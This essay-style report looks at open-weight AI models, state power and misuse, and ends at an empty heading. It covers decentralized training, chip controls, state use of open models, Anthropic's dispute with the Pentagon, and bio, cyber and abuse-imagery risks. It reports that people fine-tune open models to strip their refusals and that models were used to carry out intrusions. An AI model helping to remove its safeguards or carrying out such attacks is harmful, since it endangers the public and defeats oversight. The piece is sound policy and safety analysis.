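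Using volunteers' computers also brings risks that an agency doesn't face. A group that sends leaked files to thousands of strangers' computers has to assume that some of them work for the government. Pooled computers are better suited to work on public material, such as searching published contracts for signs of corruption.

Another way to get more compute is to find an ally who already has it. A university, a court's technical office or a friendly foreign company might own thousands of chips. If a large cloud company sided with the courts, it could have many times as many chips as the agency. In the United States, the most important protection against a state advantage in compute may therefore be that companies own most of it and remain free to refuse the government.

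### Training over the internet

Pooled hardware could in principle also train new models, so open models would no longer depend on a few large developers. This is harder than sharing out documents, because the chips' copies of the weights have to stay in sync. In a data centre, the chips exchange corrections over very fast cables after every small batch of text. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3.

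Researchers have got around much of the problem by making the machines communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. In tests, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Other methods compress what the sites send.

The largest such run so far combined both ideas. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Each site trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent an update compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a scoring system checked whether each contribution improved the model. The finished model got 67.1% of the questions right on a broad test of academic knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.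 Clark judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use the Covenant model in 2023 or 2024.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is roughly 0.1% of Grok 4's training compute, and a smaller share of what the newest frontier models used. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are more powerful than H100s, so the run was not open to people with ordinary computers. About 20 participants contributed at a time.

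A smaller run came closer to the popular idea of decentralized training. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Even over home connections, the network was 63% as efficient as a data centre using H100s. But by the same rule of thumb, the run used only about 0.005% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

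Small models can still improve in other ways. In a 70-day contest that ended in August 2026, participants took turns improving on the best version so far of a model about as small as the one Avraham and colleagues trained. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the winning model scored 75.3% on the knowledge test, well above Covenant-72B. The developers do not name the training data or say whether they checked it for the test questions, so the comparison may overstate how good their model is.

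Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times the growth rate at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch considers this technically feasible but doubts that volunteers and small companies can assemble enough chips this decade. Growth in the largest internet training runs has also slowed. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times the compute of Consilience 40B, which Nous Research had trained over the internet earlier. Large companies can also use the same techniques to link their own distant data centres, so better methods do not necessarily narrow the gap.

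These projects are less independent of governments than the word "decentralized" suggests. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that a government could order to stop providing it. In Agora, a single service admits new machines to the run. Organisers could replace either service, but perhaps not quickly in a crisis.

Agora's design also conflicts with private use. Each participant holds only part of the model, and Agora's developers have worked on preventing anyone from extracting the complete weights, so that contributors can share the income. That income might pay for larger training runs, but a citizen could not keep such a model on a laptop.

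### Controls inside the chip

Governments could also gain control over chips they neither own nor seize. Gomes surveys proposals to build controls into AI hardware. With "attestation", a chip produces a signed statement of what it is running, much as the enclaves in private cloud services do. The chip could then limit the computing it does for unapproved programs. "Geofencing" would stop a chip from working outside permitted places, which might help prevent smuggling.

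Gomes supports these controls as an alternative to restricting open models. People could download any model they liked, and the hardware would stop the most dangerous uses. He wants an international body, similar in function to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the system, and recognises that it would need protections for civil liberties.

In a power grab, access to computing power would depend on who could change the list of approved programs and places. A government with that authority could remotely switch off every AI chip in a rebellious province, or drastically slow the civic group's eight chips while the agency's 100,000 kept running. Dividing the authority among several countries would make this harder, because no government could change the rules alone. Chips sold before the controls took effect would not be subject to them, so for some years older chips might be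 the group's best protection.

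## Force, law and the state's own use of open models

A state keeps its police, courts, prisons and soldiers whatever models its citizens run, and it can give orders to the companies that run the phone and internet networks. Even if a civic group had as many chips as the security agency and an equally good model, the agency could still seize the group's computers and detain its staff until an election was over. The state can also download open weights itself.

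### What a model can do against the police

Private AI helps with reading, writing and planning, which make up much of the work of resisting a government, but governments often respond by other means, such as force.

| What the state does | What a private model can add | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Police detain an organiser | Her colleagues can draft a petition for her release that night and take over her work | Whether the police obey the judge |
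| Prosecutors charge her | Her lawyer can search thousands of pages of evidence for contradictions | A verdict the court has already settled on |
| Officials deny that soldiers fired on a crowd | Witnesses can sort hundreds of videos by time and place | Whether the soldiers fire again |
| Police track protesters' phones | Organisers can get help setting up encrypted messaging | Location records at the phone company, or an informer in the group |
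| The government cuts the internet | A local model keeps working | Messages still have no network to travel on |

Legal help from an open model matters most during a gradual power grab, while judges still rule against the government and officials still comply. People who cannot afford a lawyer gain the most, but they have to check what the model writes. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing nonexistent cases that a model generated. A better brief changes little in Russia, where courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a hundred.

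Documentation is useful even when the courts have failed, because the evidence can be used later. On 29 October 2025, Tanzania's government began a five-day internet blackout while its forces put down election protests. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a yearly count of shutdowns for the campaign group Access Now, quotes an activist who says that people filmed the killings and smuggled the footage out in small batches. The footage became essential evidence once the blackout ended. Filming didn't stop the shooting, and the witnesses managed without a local model, though one could have helped to index and translate the footage.

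Wide access to AI also gives officials a new excuse, that the footage is fake. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this excuse in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. A politician who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support among people who had read about it, but the claim had no clear effect on those who had seen it on video. They ran the experiments before anyone could generate convincing video cheaply, so video may now give witnesses less protection against this excuse.

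### When the government cuts the network

Rosson and Anthonio count at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, accounting for 125 shutdowns. Another 64, in 19 countries, came during protests and political instability. The authorities admitted to only a third of these outside India, where the law requires them to publish shutdown orders. Seventy shutdowns coincided with murder, torture or other grave abuses.

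The total includes very different events. Kenya's block on the messaging app Telegram during school exams counts as a shutdown, and so does Togo's slowing of the whole internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months. The coalition that reports shutdowns has also grown from about 70 groups in 2016 to more than 366, so some of the long-term rise may come from better detection. One of the worst cases was in Iran, which imposed a national blackout during mass protests in January 2026. By 12 February, a human rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings.

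Someone who downloaded a model before an internet shutdown can still ask it how to treat a wound. But the people who most need to coordinate, such as the organisers of a march in six cities, need a network far more than a model.

Governments and armed forces have cut off satellite internet, which was supposed to solve this problem. They did so 14 times in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024.

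Cutting people off can also backfire. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people protested, police killed at least 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Some of the protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate who should lead the interim government. Controlling the network gives a government a lot of power, but doesn't guarantee that it will survive once it has lost much of the public's support.

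### Larger crowds and fewer victories

It seems natural to expect that better tools for organising will help protesters win. Earlier technology gives a mixed answer.

The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied how the spread of VK, Russia's version of Facebook, affected the Russian protests of 2011. They found that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. The protests were the largest in Russia for years, but Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency within months.

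Resistance campaigns have become less likely to succeed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019 and found that nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when about 65% succeeded. After 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones succeeded.

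The decline coincided with the spread of smartphones and social media, though that doesn't show they caused it. Chenoweth suspects that digital organising lets movements draw large crowds before they have built the organisation to do anything else, and that governments have learned to watch and infiltrate them online. Crowds have also shrunk relative to the population. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010.

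AI might help with some of this by training marshals and negotiators, as the Bolivian team's Tarkus is meant to. That addresses Chenoweth's complaint better than another way of advertising a march. But Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns often win when soldiers, police and officials change sides. People do that because of who is in the crowd and what their own families think, and it isn't obvious that a model can do much to persuade them. If the government has replaced these people with machines, a campaign can't win by persuading them at all.

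### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurement of AI's effect on protest is of facial recognition, an older kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether it had helped local police in China prevent unrest. The study combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies, drawn from a government database of about three million purchasing contracts. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

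One study found that police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after local unrest. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places with the most of it also have the most unrest, and a simple comparison could make it look as though the technology causes protests.

The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which nobody controls. They combined 18 weather measurements with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day to predict when each prefecture (a district below the level of a province) was likely to see unrest. Then they checked whether the same weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

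An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's stock of police AI cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. The same increase in the combined stock of police AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras without AI had no such effect. Neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than just from prefectures with more police AI being richer or better run.

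The result is credible but not conclusive. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other feature of the places that bought heavily could explain part of it. In the simplest calculation, the estimate for AI alone is only weakly significant, though it becomes more significant when the researchers account for population. They also say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

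Wide access to facial-recognition software doesn't give citizens an equivalent to the state's system. Protesters could download the same software, but they don't have cameras on every street or a register of 30 million faces. A few people have used the technology to identify police instead. In 2020 a Belarusian developer, Andrew Maximov, showed software that he said could identify masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. That might make some officers hesitate, but it doesn't stop the rest from making arrests.

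Open language models give the state less of an advantage than facial recognition does, because writing a leaflet or a legal brief doesn't require a camera network. But officials can download the models too.

### What governments have done with open models

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a chatbot that Chinese researchers built from one of Meta's early Llama models and fine-tuned to gather intelligence and answer military questions. Some of the researchers were from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They published a paper on it in June 2024, and Reuters brought it to wide attention that November.

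The model achieved little, as far as outsiders can tell. It had 13 billion weights, which was small even then, and the researchers trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount compared with the text used to train a leading model. They reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured that or say whether the army used it. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but that did not stop the researchers. A few days after the story appeared, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

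Another Chinese paper from 2024 described using Llama for "intelligence policing", which meant processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that people had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to the users' sales material, the tool watched for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on a Llama model. OpenAI banned the users' accounts, but Meta had no way to revoke their access to Llama.

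Such cases also involve closed services. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI could see the request and ban the user, but if the user had run a model locally, nobody outside their office would have known about it.

There is less evidence on whether states use open models for censorship. A Chinese dataset leaked in 2025 contained 133,000 examples of text for a language model to check for politically sensitive subjects, such as rural poverty and corrupt police. The dataset didn't show which model this was or whether its weights were public.

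These cases show that officials want such tools and that licences don't stop them, but not that open weights have made any government much stronger so far. Most also involve models much weaker than those anyone can download in late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what a police force could do now.

By 2025, about a dozen Chinese military tenders had named DeepSeek. The army could presumably have obtained DeepSeek's models even if the company had never published them. Keeping Meta's Llama closed would at most have slowed a project of doubtful value.

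### Anthropic's refusal

A government that uses a company's closed model has to deal with the company. In 2026 Anthropic tested what that is worth.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to remove every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous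 warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision.

Amodei argued that a promise to obey the law would still allow a good deal of AI surveillance, because existing law was not written with it in mind. His argument about autonomous weapons was more practical. He said Claude was not reliable enough and mistakes could be grave.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work if it did not give way by five o'clock on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company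 as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then forbade the military's contractors and suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

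Alongside its abuse of Anthropic, the administration made a serious argument. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces, while Amodei is unelected and his company answers to its shareholders. A company that can veto the surveillance of Americans can also veto an operation that the public supports. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, complained that Anthropic expected the military to call for permission if it wanted an exception.

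The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The official justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions, and the government no longer argued that Claude was riskier than other AI models. But the department had also blacklisted the company under a second law, which the federal appeals court in Washington reviews. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court upheld the designation on 25 September by a divided vote, ruling that Hegseth had acted within his authority. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it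 has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So a supplier can say no, but it is still unclear how severely the government may punish it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and other companies have probably noticed that risk.

### How much a supplier can refuse

Anthropic had less control over the military's copies of Claude than the argument about vetoes implies. The California court found it undisputed that once the company had delivered a model to the department's systems, it could not see users' questions, change the model or switch it off. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have found out only through the press, if at all.

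In this respect, a closed model on a classified network is surprisingly like an open one. Its developer has three kinds of influence left.

It can refuse to supply the next model, which matters more the faster AI improves.

A developer can train its model to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused to answer some of its questions. The agency needed Anthropic's help to resolve this. With an open model, it could have fine-tuned the refusals away itself, and a secret police force could do the same.

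A company that supplies AI to the government can also object publicly. Because Anthropic did so in early 2026, the public learned that the Pentagon would accept no contractual ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and legislators, judges and voters had time to respond. If a ministry had simply downloaded an open model such as Kimi K3, the public would not have learned this from the download.

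Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights are, against expectations, a tool of state control, because a government that holds them doesn't depend on a vendor's policies, finances or staff. His claim that open models have already caught up with the frontier is too strong, given the lags that AISI and Epoch AI have measured. But a model several months behind the frontier is good enough for reading intercepted messages, and the rest of his argument is hard to dispute. Officials want a model that no company can switch off for the same reason that civil libertarians want journalists to have one that the government can't.

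The Pentagon may be turning to open models. On 1 May it announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with companies including Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. TechSpot took the choice of these two companies as a sign of a push towards open-source AI.

### Another vendor

Advocates of open release can reply that a determined government doesn't need open weights, because it can train its own model or buy from someone else. On this view, keeping weights secret would hardly affect the state, and only citizens would lose.

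Events in Washington support this. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The May agreements covered eight companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026): Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. DW reports that the department will put their AI to "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording that Anthropic had rejected. The government did not give up Anthropic's technology altogether, either. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency was using Mythos.

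One company's refusal therefore did little to hinder the American state. Most of the frontier developers would have had to refuse together to make a difference, and the government was ready to punish the first to refuse. Withholding weights would restrain the Chinese government even less, because China has its own developers and a law that obliges them to help the intelligence services.

The reply is weaker for the many countries that cannot train a good model. Their governments can buy AI systems from abroad, and *AI-tocracy* suggests that they will find willing sellers. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies, and a company became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest. But buying a system takes money, and usually also foreign engineers and the continuing goodwill of the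 seller's government. A junta under sanctions may have trouble getting all of these. With open weights it needs only some chips and a few competent programmers, so publishing the weights probably adds something to its power.

The reply also assumes that the people seizing power have the authority of the whole state. A president can order the Pentagon to change suppliers, but a colonel plotting a coup would have to get a contract past purchasing officers, lawyers and the vendor's staff, any of whom might ask what it was for. The colonel could avoid those questions by downloading an open model.

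How much citizens and the state would each lose without open weights depends on the country. An American would lose a private model that no company or official can withdraw, while the Pentagon would lose almost nothing. In Myanmar, where the army carried out or provoked many of the 95 shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio counted in 2025, the generals might lose something too. But they bombed towns and cut the phone lines without a language model, and the people sheltering from them have fewer substitutes for open models.

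## Whether wide access makes misuse worse

Criminals can download the same open models as a junta and the people trying to protect themselves from it. The case for wide access depends on the harm from criminal use being bearable. Whether it is depends on how much more an open model helps an attacker than a closed model or a textbook would, and on whether potential victims can use the same model to defend themselves.

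### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

People misuse closed models too, but a developer who publishes the weights loses most of the means of stopping them.

Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and share the result, so one skilled person can supply thousands of unskilled ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have deliberately modified to remove refusals. People have made hundreds of these from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

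The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. This privacy protects journalists who work with leaked files, but nobody has found a way to give it to them without also giving it to fraudsters.

Finally, a developer cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a developer can correct a closed model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's model in the weeks before its release. It found that with the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests. The developer of an open model could make the same fix before release, but users could undo it and remove the outer filters, which, when switched on, had blocked these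 requests throughout.

Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models, accepts most of this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written for Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends more cautious limits for open models than for closed ones because the developer cannot intervene later. It adds that the largest open models take a lot of compute and expertise to run and alter, so well-resourced attackers gain the most from them. This obstacle is temporary because small models soon catch up with older large ones, as Qwen 3.8 27B did with GLM-5.2.

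### How small risks add up

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This is a sensible measure for a single release. If people can already get instructions for something dangerous from five open models, withholding a sixth that gives the same instructions doesn't make anyone safer.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to Beam, the startup's first open-weight model. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models. Reflection AI still rated its biological risk as "Limited", because comparable models were already available. GLM-5.2, for example, had scored 60.7%. All 13 models scored above 31%, which is higher than the median score of expert biologists answering questions in their own fields.

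Every release raises the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can compound. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each new open model raises that chance by a tenth. The first model raises it from 0.1% to 0.11%, which its developer can fairly call negligible. If developers release one such model a month, after two years the chance is 0.1% × 1.1²⁴, or almost 1%, nearly ten times what it was at the start.

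Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who tested gpt-oss for OpenAI before its release, argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Absolute risk is also what matters for the argument about state power, because a hedge against government monopoly requires developers to keep releasing capable models for years, and the risk from those releases accumulates.

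### Biology

In biology, most of the evidence on misuse is about what models could do. A test can show that a model could help an attacker, but not that anyone has tried to use it that way or that an attempt would succeed.

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues took the unusual step of testing a deliberately altered model as well as the one OpenAI planned to release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable, and then trained it further on biology.

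The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On SecureBio's tests, the altered model roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above an open model from DeepSeek. That gap probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because DeepSeek's model had not received the same extra training.

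Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to closed models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. People can now probably download open models as capable as some of these. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model, had about the same overall ability in June 2026 as a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

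*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading closed models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Pooling all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

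This is the best evidence that the danger was modest in 2025, but it is already out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them bad advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, better models will remove that obstacle, though novices will still have to do the lab work themselves.

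AI already helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Misuse also requires laboratory work, but in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that this offers much protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

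Reflection AI's trial is less reassuring than the company suggests. The company gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 on a scale that gave credit for each essential part of the plan. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had no comparison group without AI, and for a weapon that could cause a pandemic, the rare person who gets far matters more than the typical result.

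Evidence of attempted misuse comes almost entirely from closed services. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse of Claude that it had stopped over the previous eight months. The report included five biology cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The five cases may not have been attempts to build weapons. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the journalist Dustin Volz explains that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

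Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with an AI model's help. The absence of attacks so far is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a danger that is rare and growing. A single serious attack would also give a government an excuse for emergency powers.

### Hacking

Open models are further along in hacking, and testers can measure it more directly because the task is done entirely on computers. In July 2026 Britain's AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's own service. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest closed models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off:

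| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Known browser flaws that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The one complete attack shows that Kimi K3 can break into a small, badly defended network by itself once somebody gives it a way in. The simulation, which AISI had also used for GLM-5.2, had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Still, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

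Progress has been fast. A year earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had both failed all of OpenAI's simulated networks unless the testers gave them hints. By September, two months after the tests of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Because closed models remained ahead, each new open model could have passed a test of marginal risk against them.

Open models can also make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but someone attacking thousands of poorly protected businesses may not mind if most attempts fail.

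Open models come with patchy safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an obviously malicious purpose. But when testers asked it to develop attacks on real software without stating such a purpose, it never refused. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams.

Yet the best-documented incidents involved closed models. Fortune (2025) reported on an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to do the hacking and not just to advise them. Anthropic, which called it the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 and shut the campaign down. It said the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The attackers who got into Hugging Face's network in the summer of 2026 used OpenAI's models.

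These incidents show that closed services don't prevent serious misuse, which weakens the case for keeping models closed. But they are poor evidence that attackers prefer closed models. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. If a gang runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines, its victims may notice the intrusion without learning which model the gang used. The public record will therefore understate attacks with open models, and nobody knows by how much.

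### Fraud and sexual abuse

The clearest harm so far comes from image generators, which are much less capable than the models that worry biologists. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A company that runs a closed image service can block such requests and report the people who make them, but nobody can do that when a modified model runs on a private computer.

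This case also shows the limits of waiting for defences to catch up. An offender can use an older model, so the lag between open and closed models offers no protection. Even if every developer stopped releasing image models tomorrow, existing copies would still work.

Fraud is harder to attribute to wide access. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, but say there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Scammers used email and telephones before they had language models, and many now use closed services. But open models let them avoid one countermeasure. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can add hidden markers to everything its closed model produces, while someone running an open model can remove them. That makes fake messages harder to filter and trace.

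### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Supporters of open release reply that potential victims get the same models as attackers. In July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, many technology companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights, arguing that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, denying that he wanted a ban and agreeing that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, possibly in secret, and said this danger didn't depend on whether those models were open. His second worry was misuse, because he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he wrote that a capable model might quickly help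 someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and production of Covid-19 vaccines.

The vaccine example is fair, although the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than "years" suggests. Regulators approved them within twelve months of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Making and delivering billions of doses then took much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime. Better AI could shorten the design stage, but that was already the quickest part. The first half of Amodei's argument has less support, since nobody has shown that a current model lets a novice make such a weapon. He says rigorous testing before release should settle the question, and wants it mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open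 and closed.

Software favours defenders more because a fix, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy, and a company can search its own code before attackers see it. Tse and colleagues argue that open models help because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own systems, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to analyse the attack on it. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a defender has to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang adds that defenders cannot safely hand critical systems to AI tools that still make mistakes. Attackers can tolerate far more errors. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

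The claim that everybody benefits equally makes little sense for abuse images. A child in a fake image gains nothing from having the same generator as the person who made the image.

So the letter's claim is plausible for well-run organisations defending their own software, but weak for pandemics and personal abuse. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model cannot limit its use to software defence.

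### What Project Glasswing achieved

Giving defenders a model before attackers get it should help, at least with software. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Project Glasswing tested this by giving Anthropic's partners early access to Mythos Preview starting in April 2026.

Anthropic and its partners found flaws much faster than anybody fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% had a recorded fix, two months after GLM-5.3 gave everyone much of the same hacking ability.

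The figure probably understates what the project achieved. Some reports must have been recent, maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger didn't yet list as fixed, and one repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people. But someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and finding flaws faster with a model only adds to their backlog.

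Releasing Mythos openly in April would have let more people help, including maintainers whom Anthropic had not invited. It would also have let attackers start searching the same software on the same day. Open release would probably have been worse, because so few repairs were finished even with a five-month head start. Staged access still looks better than immediate release for this kind of ability, but it won't improve safety much unless someone also pays for the repairs.

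### Making open models safer

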